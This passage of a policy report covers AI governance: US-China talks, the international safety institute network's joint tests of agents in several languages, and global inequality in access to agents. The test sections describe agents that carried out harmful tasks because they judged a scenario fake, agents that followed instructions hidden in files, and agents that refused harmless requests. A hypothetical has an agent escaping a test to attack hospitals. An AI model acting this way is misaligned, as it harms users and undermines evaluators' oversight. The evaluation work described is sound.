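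Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. If Bucknall and colleagues are right about what rivals can safely share, the channel should be easier to set up than the exchange of testing practices.

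A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th, but there has been no public confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen earlier that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would be an important commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Without a text, outsiders can't tell what counts as a major decision or as human involvement.

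Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Both governments apparently think they can warn each other about accidents while trying to beat each other.

An incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese agent escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals, a quick explanation might keep the US government from treating the attack as an act of war. But a government can only pass on what its own developers have told it, and OpenAI did not write to Australia until four weeks after its security team had documented the break-in. The channel also covers only two countries, so neither published text would entitle Indonesia to be notified if an American agent attacked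 a hospital in Jakarta.

### The few binding rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty mainly covers how public authorities use AI, and it exempts national security. It would not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous agent or a government from cutting off foreign users.

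The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers who sell the most capable models in the EU must assess the models' risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. But the Act is the law of one large market, and other governments have not agreed to it.

No treaty sets limits on frontier models themselves. More than 20 countries backed the call from Finland and Norway for control of such models, but the United States, which has the most developers, opposes a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to watch it", VOA reported. China has founded WAICO, whose members have so far committed to safe AI only in general terms.

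### The Network and its members

Governments have made more progress in agreeing on methods than on duties, mostly through the safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 so that their governments could evaluate frontier models for themselves, according to TIME. Other countries followed, and on 21 November 2024 representatives met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's founding statement (2024) describes its members as technical organisations.

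The Network launched with ten members and had the same ten in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has announced a safety institute and China has set up a counterpart. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. The Network therefore includes the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but not China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. It also includes very few of the countries that will depend entirely on agents made elsewhere.

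At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The official statement described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

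Two leading members had already dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Fuelle and Lang recount that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the Paris summit, and that the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. The network's new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of safety, whatever the other members' reasons were. The members' work seems to have changed less than the name, since they were comparing test methods both before and after the San Diego meeting.

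### What the institutes have agreed about testing

After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

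The members had not agreed on how much evaluators should publish, which tests should come first when money is short, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The last is a serious gap for agents, because a good result for the model alone does not show that a bank's agent is safe with customers' accounts.

The Network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the settings and scoring rules that evaluators must match to compare results. It also covers capability elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), keeping records and finding bugs.

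Three institutes published their own answers to the open questions at the same time. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests for whole systems. Canada's recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding details that could help someone make a weapon or get past a safeguard. France's advises evaluators with limited means to start from the decision their results will inform, and to first run tests that need few resources to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

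Much of this guidance is sensible laboratory practice, and a new institute in a small country could save months by following it. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two governments could still draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

### The first two joint tests

Most of what the institutes know about comparing results comes from running tests together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, before the Network's launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three existing benchmarks covering general knowledge in 14 languages, reading comprehension, and school mathematics.

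Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a "proof-of-concept". Its purpose was to learn how to run a test jointly, and technical staff met every week to coordinate it. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, acknowledged that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much.

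Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. The institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and copyright. They also tested whether an AI model can grade the answers as reliably as a person, because people who know both AI safety and a language such as Telugu are scarce and expensive to hire.

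Both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied with the language and the type of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to check the grader by trying different models and changing the wording and language of its instructions.

Nine members took part in the second test, and the same nine in the third. The United States was missing both times.

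### The third test: leaks and fraud

The first two tests used models that only answered questions. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The institutes tested two unnamed models for leaks and fraud in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. Each language had 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, along with ten fraud tasks that Kenya had written. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not steal real money.

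| Type of task | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Retrieve somebody else's chat history | The agent refuses | It carries out any part of the request |
| A harmless request with a malicious instruction hidden in the material | A file the agent is reading tells it to send the user's money to a stranger | It ignores or rejects the hidden instruction | It follows the instruction, or refuses the harmless request |
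| A harmless request that is unclear or unexpectedly risky | Post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | It does the task safely or asks for clarification | It leaks something, refuses, or cannot do the task |

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. The best pass rates in the second joint test, which involved only conversation, had been about 99%. Seah and colleagues cautiously conclude that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but they note that the tests used different models and covered different subjects.

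Not every fail in these figures means that an agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third type of task, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that isn't capable enough to do damage therefore gets a poor safety score, and it might do more damage once its developer makes it more capable.

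Overall, the agents passed slightly more tasks in English (about 40%) than in the other languages, but this was true only of Model A. The other languages had no consistent order. Model B answered only about half of the Telugu tasks in Telugu, so a Telugu speaker who cannot read English would find it hard to use.

The Korean institute ran extra tests on models of different sizes and found that the larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception that a grading error may explain. Model A's advantage over Model B fits this pattern. The evidence is thin, but if the pattern holds, people who can afford only a small model may get an agent that is less safe as well as less capable.

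Some agents realised that the scenario was not real. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number with it. It did so, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B. The test cannot show whether those agents would have refused a real request.

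### The third test: hacking

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The tests used two open-source models, Model E and Model F, and two benchmarks made up mostly of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 such tasks at a professional level, and InterCode has 79 tasks that are much easier.

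The institutes wanted to find out how much the result depends on how the test is run. They first ran the same basic version, giving each agent ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Then they changed one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools, the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. A higher temperature made Model E worse but hardly affected Model F. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. Model F could solve over half of the InterCode tasks with 125,000 tokens, but neither model solved much more than 5% of the Cybench tasks with slightly more tokens.

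The token limit showed how a single number can mislead. Model E used up all its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, while Model F usually gave up long before the limit. When the institutes doubled the limit, Model E solved hardly any more tasks, because it had been spending its tokens on approaches that led nowhere. An evaluator who hadn't read the records of what the agents did might have concluded that Model E was a dangerous hacker held back by the token limit.

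### Why the results are hard to compare

Translation caused much of the trouble. For an agent test, the institutes had to translate both the tasks and about 1,000 simulated tools, and the two had to match. Suppose a task in Hindi asks the agent to send a file to Priya, but the simulated address book still has her name in Latin letters. The agent may not find her and may fail the task, even though its Hindi and judgement are fine. Seah and colleagues report that mismatches of this kind sometimes made tools fail, and that the institutes could not check every translated function.

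People also graded the same behaviour differently. It can be unclear, for example, whether an agent has leaked a patient's details if it sends them to her doctor without removing her name. The institutes discussed such cases but did not settle all of them beforehand. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more often marked cases as impossible to judge.

AI graders did not solve this problem. One disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and in one case both considered it harmless to ask an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In Mandarin Chinese, however, they were stricter than the humans. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are spoken in countries that may have the most to gain from cheap automatic testing because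 they have few human evaluators.

The institutes ran the tests on leaks and fraud only once for each model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near one half, chance alone could easily move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction. Small differences, such as the advantage of English, may therefore be due to chance.

In the cybersecurity tests, Model F solved 57% of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did so on 49%. If an agent solves a task half the time, two laboratories that each make a single attempt will disagree half the time, even with the same model and settings. Running each task five times removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and running it ten times reduced it only slightly more.

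The same setting can affect models differently. Model F had extra limits on which words it could choose, which probably explains why a higher temperature affected it less than it affected Model E. A laboratory that reports only the temperature leaves out information others need to repeat its work.

The European Commission drew a slightly different lesson in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), noting that small changes in a test's design can significantly affect the results. That was true of translation and grading, but mostly not of the hacking tests, where several changes that might have affected the results did not. Institutes may therefore be able to compare results across countries without agreeing on every detail, provided that they use the same tasks, make several attempts and check the grading.

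### What members get from the Network

So far, the institutes have mainly become better at running comparable tests, which has some practical value for countries without frontier developers. Kenya contributed tasks based on its own experience of fraud, and the Network tested agents in Kiswahili, which a developer in California might not have done unprompted. An institute that knows how to test agents can also, without anyone's permission, examine the open-weight models that its citizens download.

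The results are less useful to somebody choosing an agent. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the aim was to improve methods, not to rank models. It withholds the models' names, so a ministry in Nairobi could not use the results to decide which one to buy, and the models were soon out of date.

Even a member institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model, as Britain found in September when it could not examine Mythos 5.1 before release. A bad result does not oblige anyone to act. If all ten institutes found the same agent dangerous, its developer could still release it unless a national law forbade that. Members have not promised each other access either, and Washington refused Britain an exemption from the June order while Britain was the Network's coordinator.

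Defenders of the Network can reply that it has lasted because it requires so little of its members. The American administration mocked concern about safety at the Paris summit but has stayed in the Network, and the other institutes published their tests of agents only five months after that summit. The guidance on best practice came out the month after the June order cut most members off from two models. If the Network had demanded a right to inspect American models or a guarantee of access to them, the United States would probably have left, and the remaining members would have lost their link to the government that supervises most frontier developers.

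Fuelle and Lang add that testing serves governments that care mainly about adoption rather than catastrophic risk. A hospital, for example, will hesitate to buy an agent that nobody can show to be reliable. In 2025 the two urged governments not to lose the progress they had made on risk by concentrating on adoption alone. Test methods also take years to develop. If an accident persuades governments to accept binding duties, they will need a reliable way to tell whether an agent meets them, and it would be too late to start developing one then.

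This is a good argument for keeping the Network, and the record mostly supports it. But the Network has survived more easily because no member has yet had to give up much for its work. The American institute contributed software for one of the hacking benchmarks and sent a representative to the Vancouver meeting where the results came out, but it was not among the institutes that ran the second or third test. So the country whose models matter most does not always participate fully, even in technical work this modest.

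## What equitable access to AI agents means and how far apart countries are

Working-age people in rich countries are nearly twice as likely to use generative AI as those in poorer ones. That estimate counts anyone who has opened a chatbot, and researchers have no comparable figures for agents. Two experiments suggest that countries may differ more in how much they benefit from AI than in how much they use it, because people need other skills to benefit and because a weak agent can lose to a stronger one. How much of this is unfair depends on whether fairness means equally good agents for everyone, a guaranteed minimum, or a say in how companies and governments build and control agents.

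### Three dimensions of access

Sharp and colleagues divide access into availability, quality and quantity. Availability has two layers. An agent is structurally available if a provider offers it in the user's country, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible only if the user can also afford it, understand its language and work out how to use it. A nurse in rural Malawi may be allowed to open an account with an American provider but still have no usable agent, because she buys mobile data in small amounts and the agent's Chichewa is poor. Low use doesn't always mean there is a barrier, since some people and organisations choose not to use agents.

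Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how fast it works, how reliable it is, which tools it can use, and its disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. Reasoning limits how difficult a task the agent can do, and tool use determines whether it can act or only give advice. Good reasoning may also spread more widely than tool use, because computing could get cheaper while the owners of websites and databases continue to keep agents out.

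*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of exclusion as the main remaining obstacle for agents online. Platforms can block an agent or make it work badly, often secretly, and American law gives them wide discretion to do so. Amazon and WhatsApp both restrict automated access in their terms of service. The paper proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. The paper deals with American law, but many of the largest platforms are American, so how that law treats agents will also affect people in other countries, such as a shopkeeper in Lagos who uses one.

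The number of agents matters because several agents can try different approaches to a problem at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on hard tasks. A group of weaker agents can even outperform a stronger one if they differ from each other. Copies of the same agent tend to duplicate each other's work, so the benefit of adding more falls quickly. A country without frontier agents might therefore partly compensate by running a variety of open-weight ones, if it had enough chips.

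Sharp and colleagues call AI agents delegates rather than tools because users hand over whole goals to them. This distinction affects how far earlier research can reassure poorer countries. Several studies of firms found that AI assistants helped inexperienced staff most, which would narrow gaps, but those staff used AI as a tool and stayed in charge of the work. Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that the effect would last if agents ran entire processes with little human input.

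### Applying the scheme to countries

Parts of this scheme apply easily to countries. Availability depends on whether providers, foreign governments and the country's own laws allow residents to use an agent. Quality is that of the best version residents can get, and quantity depends on their money and the computing power they can access.

Access to agents can vary widely within a country. If the banks in a capital city run thousands of agents and the rest of the population has none, the national average may still look respectable. A government can also change its country's access in ways that a consumer can't, by building data centres, paying for a national model or banning foreign ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, but people there can use capable Chinese agents, so a count of American products would be a poor measure of their access.

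The scheme also gives too little weight to security of supply. Sharp and colleagues discuss users' dependence on agents, but treat it as a reason the three dimensions matter more, not as a fourth dimension. This is reasonable for a person who can switch providers, but works less well for countries. On 11 June 2026, a British hospital could buy the same Fable 5 as an American one, and as much of it, so the two were equal on all three dimensions. The next day, the US government required a licence for the British hospital's use of it.

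The three dimensions also do not cover harm from agents that a country does not use. More ChatGPT subscriptions in Australia, for example, would not have protected Australians from the break-in at their Medicare portal. A country could have fair access to agents without fair protection from them, or the reverse.

### How many people use AI

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with the latest figures, from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

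| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says. But the ratio between their rates of use has hardly changed, because use is growing at about the same rate in both groups.

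A country's ranking has little to do with whether it builds the models. The United Arab Emirates came first in the latest figures, at 73.3%, and Singapore second, at 64.3%. The United States was 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3%. This fits Edgerton's view that countries can do well with technology invented elsewhere, at least while the inventors keep selling it.

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data on its own platforms, adjusted for factors such as internet access and operating system popularity. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* explains that the count includes everyone who visited one of 19 AI tools, whether once or every day. It also reports doubts about the estimates for countries where fewer people use Microsoft products, and objects to the "North" and "South" labels because the "North" includes the Emirates and Singapore.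 Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are more uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

China matters most here because of its size. Microsoft put China's AI usage rate at 16.4% in early 2026, well below Chinese official figures. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft's next edition will track more AI services, which should raise the Chinese rate in particular. If Microsoft counts China as part of the South, the published gap between North and South could shrink noticeably even if people's use of AI doesn't change.

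Anthropic measures use of its own model, Claude, by dividing each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2% of the people and 4% of the use scores 2. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports the scores for 121 countries as of 26 June 2026. Australia led with 6.40, Uruguay had 1.89, Brazil 0.96, Mexico 0.63 and Haiti 0.14. Use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. In September 2025, Anthropic had put India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. India nevertheless has the second-largest total use of any country, Anthropic (2026) found, so a high national total can hide low use per person.

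These differences look far larger than Microsoft's, partly because they compare single countries at the extremes instead of two large groups. Microsoft also counts a heavy user and an occasional one equally, while Anthropic measures the amount of use. Claude is one company's product, so a Haitian who uses ChatGPT or a Chinese model instead does not appear in the index.

Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person use Claude about 0.7% more relative to their population. At that rate, a country ten times as rich per person as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so use is very unequal, but somewhat less so than income. Anthropic also found that US states are converging fast enough that use per person could be equal across them in two to five years, but it found no such convergence between countries.

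More encouragingly, OpenAI's 2025 research on ChatGPT found that by May of that year, use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Sharp and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's rapid growth in poorer countries to its interface, which requires only ordinary language. However, growth rates look high in countries that start with almost no users, and a few million new users may still be a small share of a large country's population.

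Many people also know little about AI. In a survey of 36 countries in the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that a median of 50% of adults in high-income countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 27% in middle-income countries. In the middle-income group, 28% had heard nothing. The survey covered no low-income countries, where awareness is probably even lower.

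### What is missing for agents

None of these figures shows how many people use agents. Microsoft's estimate counts a person who asked a chatbot one question as an AI user, the same as a company director with 500 agents at work. Most of what is known about how people use AI concerns conversation. According to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), people in the South use AI more for studying and learning new skills, while people in the North use it more for information and recommendations. The most common use of Claude in Uruguay is schoolwork.

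The figures may be becoming a less reliable guide to the use of agents. Anthropic built its index on Claude.ai, the website and app where people talk to the model. But The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data for February 2026, that programming is moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, a programming agent, accounts for a growing share. So the use that most resembles delegation is moving away from the service Anthropic uses to compare countries. It is also harder to tell which country an agent's user is in, because a firm in Nairobi may run its agents on a rented server in Ireland.

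Sharp and colleagues call automated negotiation and large-scale delegation "largely unmeasured" and suggest that researchers could count agents in use by place and income, compare free and paid agents on the same tasks, and set stronger agents against weaker ones in controlled contests. Providers already hold most of the data needed for the count.

Until someone publishes such data, the chatbot gap is only a rough guide to the agent gap, which is probably larger because agents cost more and need more technical skill. The Decoder also reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it, which would give early adopters a lasting advantage. Part of that effect may be selection, since people who get poor results are more likely to stop using it. On the other hand, an agent that takes plain instructions could eventually require less of its user than a chatbot does,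 because a chatbot's user has to carry out the advice.

### Computing power, prices and languages

Countries differ far more in computing power than in how much they use AI. In 2025, researchers working with Epoch AI, an American research institute, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that roughly 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Also in 2025, Oxford researchers found that only 32 countries had large data centres specialising in AI.

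These figures exaggerate the difference for ordinary users, who can reach a foreign data centre over the internet. They matter more to a government that wants to run its own agents. But foreign companies may own the data centres on its territory, so the chips' location is only a rough measure of how much computing power a country has. A better measure would be how much computing power its residents can use without a foreigner's permission.

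AI subscriptions are much less affordable in poorer countries, even at the same price. A typical paid chatbot subscription has cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is about 0.3% of yearly output per person in the United States, 11% in Kenya and nearly half in Malawi. Heavy users of agents have often needed plans at around $200 a month, which cost more per year than Kenya's output per person. Companies sometimes charge less in poorer countries. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.50.

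Low wages widen the gap further. If an agent costs $200 a month and does half a clerk's work, a California firm that pays its clerks $4,000 a month would save $1,800 per agent, while a firm that pays $150 would lose $125. Even at equal prices, people in rich countries could end up using most of the world's agents. The exceptions would be tasks such as radiology or contract law, if a poor country has too few people to hire for them at any wage.

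Language is a separate barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mostly speak languages with little digital text to train on, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This barrier can fall quite quickly when models improve. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for the rise in use across Asia in early 2026, when South Korea, Thailand and Japan gained most. The South Korean rate then rose another 3.5 points in one quarter. Developers had a commercial reason to improve their models' Korean, but they have much less reason to work on Lao or Chichewa. Agents with a poor grasp of a language also raise safety problems, as the Network found when it tested agents in Telugu and Kiswahili.

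### Whether access is enough

Nicholas Otis and four co-authors tested the effects of giving small businesses in Kenya an AI adviser. They randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to receive either a standard business guide or access to an AI mentor over WhatsApp. The mentor ran on GPT-4, then one of the best models, so the entrepreneurs who could use it had good access by any of the usual measures.

On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit over the following months. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Sharp and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people with equal access to AI can benefit unequally, because they differ in the skills and knowledge needed to make good use of its output.

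The mentor could only give advice, so it is not clear how the result applies to agents. An agent that also carries out the plan might help an owner who knows what to do but lacks the time, but it might also carry out a bad plan faster. The experiment used a model from 2023, and a better one might recognise that an owner is asking for the wrong thing. The result still suggests that a programme which hands out subscriptions without any training could widen differences within a country while narrowing them between countries. Such programmes also depend on other companies' rules. Pattison and colleagues list WhatsApp, which carried the advice in Kenya, among the platforms that restrict automated access.

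Zhu and co-authors studied the other problem, in which people's agents compete. In their 2025 experiment, an AI agent with a budget to keep to bought consumer goods from another AI agent, and the two settled the price without human help. The researchers varied the models to see whether the choice of agent affected the deal.

In a simulation where AI agents bargained for users, those with weaker models got worse prices. Some agents also made mistakes that a careful shopper would not, such as agreeing to pay more than their budget, so their users could lose money even against an opponent that was not especially skilled. The models are now out of date, and real buyers can walk away or compare offers. But the same disadvantage is plausible wherever agents bargain. It depends on the gap between the agents, so the owner of the weaker one may still pay more even if both improve equally.

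The two experiments cover different kinds of work. Training and local support would probably have helped the struggling Kenyan owners more than a better model, but a better model is what the weaker side in a negotiation lacks.

### Weaker versions for foreigners

Sharp and colleagues predict that foreigners will get export versions of agents that are weaker than those for customers at home. No government is publicly known to have ordered such versions. The June 2026 order cut foreigners off completely but did not lead to a weaker version of Fable 5 for them.

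Companies already sell different versions to different users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Access in these releases depends on the type of user, so an ordinary customer in Texas gets the same restricted version as one in Jakarta. The restrictions target particular dangerous abilities, not the agent's general usefulness.

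| Product | Who got the weaker version | What was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPS until May 2000 | Civilians everywhere, including Americans | Accuracy |
| Web browsers in the 1990s | Customers outside North America | Encryption |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Chinese customers | Computing speed |
| Fable 5 | The general public everywhere | Help with hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | The general public everywhere | Advanced cyber functions |

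GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a precedent for unequal access to a technology. The US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which could put a user's position off by up to about 100 metres. American forces and their allies used an encrypted signal without the errors. Civilians got round this by using a receiver at a known location to measure the error and broadcast a correction, and even the US Coast Guard ran such a service. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal for everybody.

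GPS was strictly a tiered release, because it separated soldiers from civilians rather than Americans from foreigners. But it suggests that a government will stop supplying a weaker version when users can easily get round the limits and officials have a more precise way to stop an enemy. Open-weight agents could create the first condition, and better detection of dangerous requests might create the second. Even after the civilian signal improved in 2000, the European Union built its own satellite system, Galileo, partly because it did not want to depend on a signal that Washington controlled.

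The history of web browsers is closer to what Sharp and colleagues predict. In the 1990s, American law limited the strength of encryption in exported software, so Netscape made a weaker edition of its browser for foreigners. In 1995, a French student broke a message protected by the export edition in eight days. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers discovered that attackers could still make many modern browsers and websites fall back on the old export encryption, including some websites run by the US government. Exporting deliberately weakened agents could create a similar problem if American hospitals and banks had to deal with foreign partners whose agents were easy to fool.

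Tiered releases can also become export versions without any announcement. Washington's June list of approved Mythos 5 users, all of them American, came close to this. A foreign hospital given the restricted version could check by asking whether an American hospital of the same size and with the same defences would get the full one. If so, the tier depends on nationality.

### Three standards of fairness

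Suppose an American company offers the health ministry of a low-income country a free AI agent. The agent answers questions from clinics, reorders medicines and follows up on late deliveries. It is weaker than the version that hospitals in Boston pay for, and the company can withdraw it at any time.

One standard of fairness is equal access, meaning the same agents on the same terms. The offer fails this standard. Equality matters most where agents compete, as when the ministry negotiates a vaccine's price with a manufacturer that has a better agent. But the standard is hard to apply. Charging everybody the same price would exclude the ministry, while giving every country the same number of agents per person would require an enormous transfer of computing power. The company could also make the region's ministries equal by making no offer to any of them, which would help nobody. Sharp and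 colleagues note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to good lawyers, and ask whether the scale and autonomy of agents call for a stricter standard.

The second standard is a guaranteed minimum. Sharp and colleagues discuss one version, universal basic agency, which counts agents among what the philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", the things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better agents or more of them.

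The ministry's agent may well be good enough to reorder medicines, but the offer includes no guarantee of continued access. If the company withdraws the agent after the ministry has reassigned the clerks who did this work, clinics could run out of drugs and be worse off than if the ministry had refused the offer. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few alternatives are likely to rely on agents most heavily, and so lose most from an interruption. A year's notice would remove much of this danger, as would an open-weight model that the ministry could run itself.

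It is less clear who would owe the ministry this minimum. Universal basic agency is a claim that citizens have on their own society. Rawls refused to extend his egalitarian principles to relations between countries, and argued instead for a more limited duty to help poor societies until they could support just institutions. The company, the US government or an international fund could guarantee the minimum, but none of them has agreed to. The minimum would also have to rise, because an agent that is adequate today may be useless once suppliers expect to deal only with better ones.

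The third standard is a say in how companies and governments build and control agents. Here the ministry would help decide which languages and medical tasks the company tests, and on what grounds the company could withdraw the agent. A standard of equal access would not address withdrawal, because two hospitals have equal access even if the company can withdraw the agent from both. But having a say does not guarantee access. Every UN member can speak at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and none has gained an agent from it. A ministry with two software engineers may also struggle to use its say, since it needs experts to judge the quality of the company's tests.

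The guaranteed minimum suits this case best, and the ministry should probably accept the offer if it can get a notice period and keep enough staff to manage without the agent. A say is most useful for negotiating such terms. A minimum is not enough for buying vaccines, because the result depends on how good the seller's agent is. But the ministry needs only one very good agent for that, and it could share the cost with other countries. Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines jointly through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, and a similar group could rent the best agent on the market for all its members.

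## The argument that agreement on safety can widen access

A health ministry that relies on a free foreign agent keeps it only as long as the supplier wants to provide it. Some researchers think that agreement on AI safety could give countries in this position better agents, or a firmer hold on the ones they have. The argument needs four premises:

1. Suppliers (developers and the governments that regulate them) withhold capable agents partly because they fear misuse.
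2. Agreed tests and safeguards can reduce this fear.
3. Suppliers who are less afraid will grant more access.
4. The access is worth having.

The third premise is the weakest. Most practical proposals are meant to make it true by writing access into the agreement, so that access doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

### Fear as a reason to withhold agents

The June 2026 order is good evidence for the first premise, since the US government cut off foreign users after a report about a faulty safeguard. Developers also withhold some hacking functions from most of their domestic customers, which rivalry between countries would not explain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, Centre for the Governance of AI) lists misuse among the main obstacles to sharing advanced systems.

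But fear explains only a small part of the shortage. In January 2025, according to the same report, ChatGPT was unavailable in just seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. Elsewhere, price was often the bigger obstacle. Moderate API use of one of the best models at the time cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token have fallen since, but about two billion people still have no internet connection, a problem that safety testing won't solve.

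The premise that safety fears limit access fits frontier models much better than ordinary ones. Nobody withholds a basic chatbot from Ethiopia for safety reasons. If agents continue to get better at hacking, fear will probably become a more common reason to withhold the best of them. Agreement on safety would then matter most to hospitals, banks and ministries that want frontier models, and least to the poorest users.

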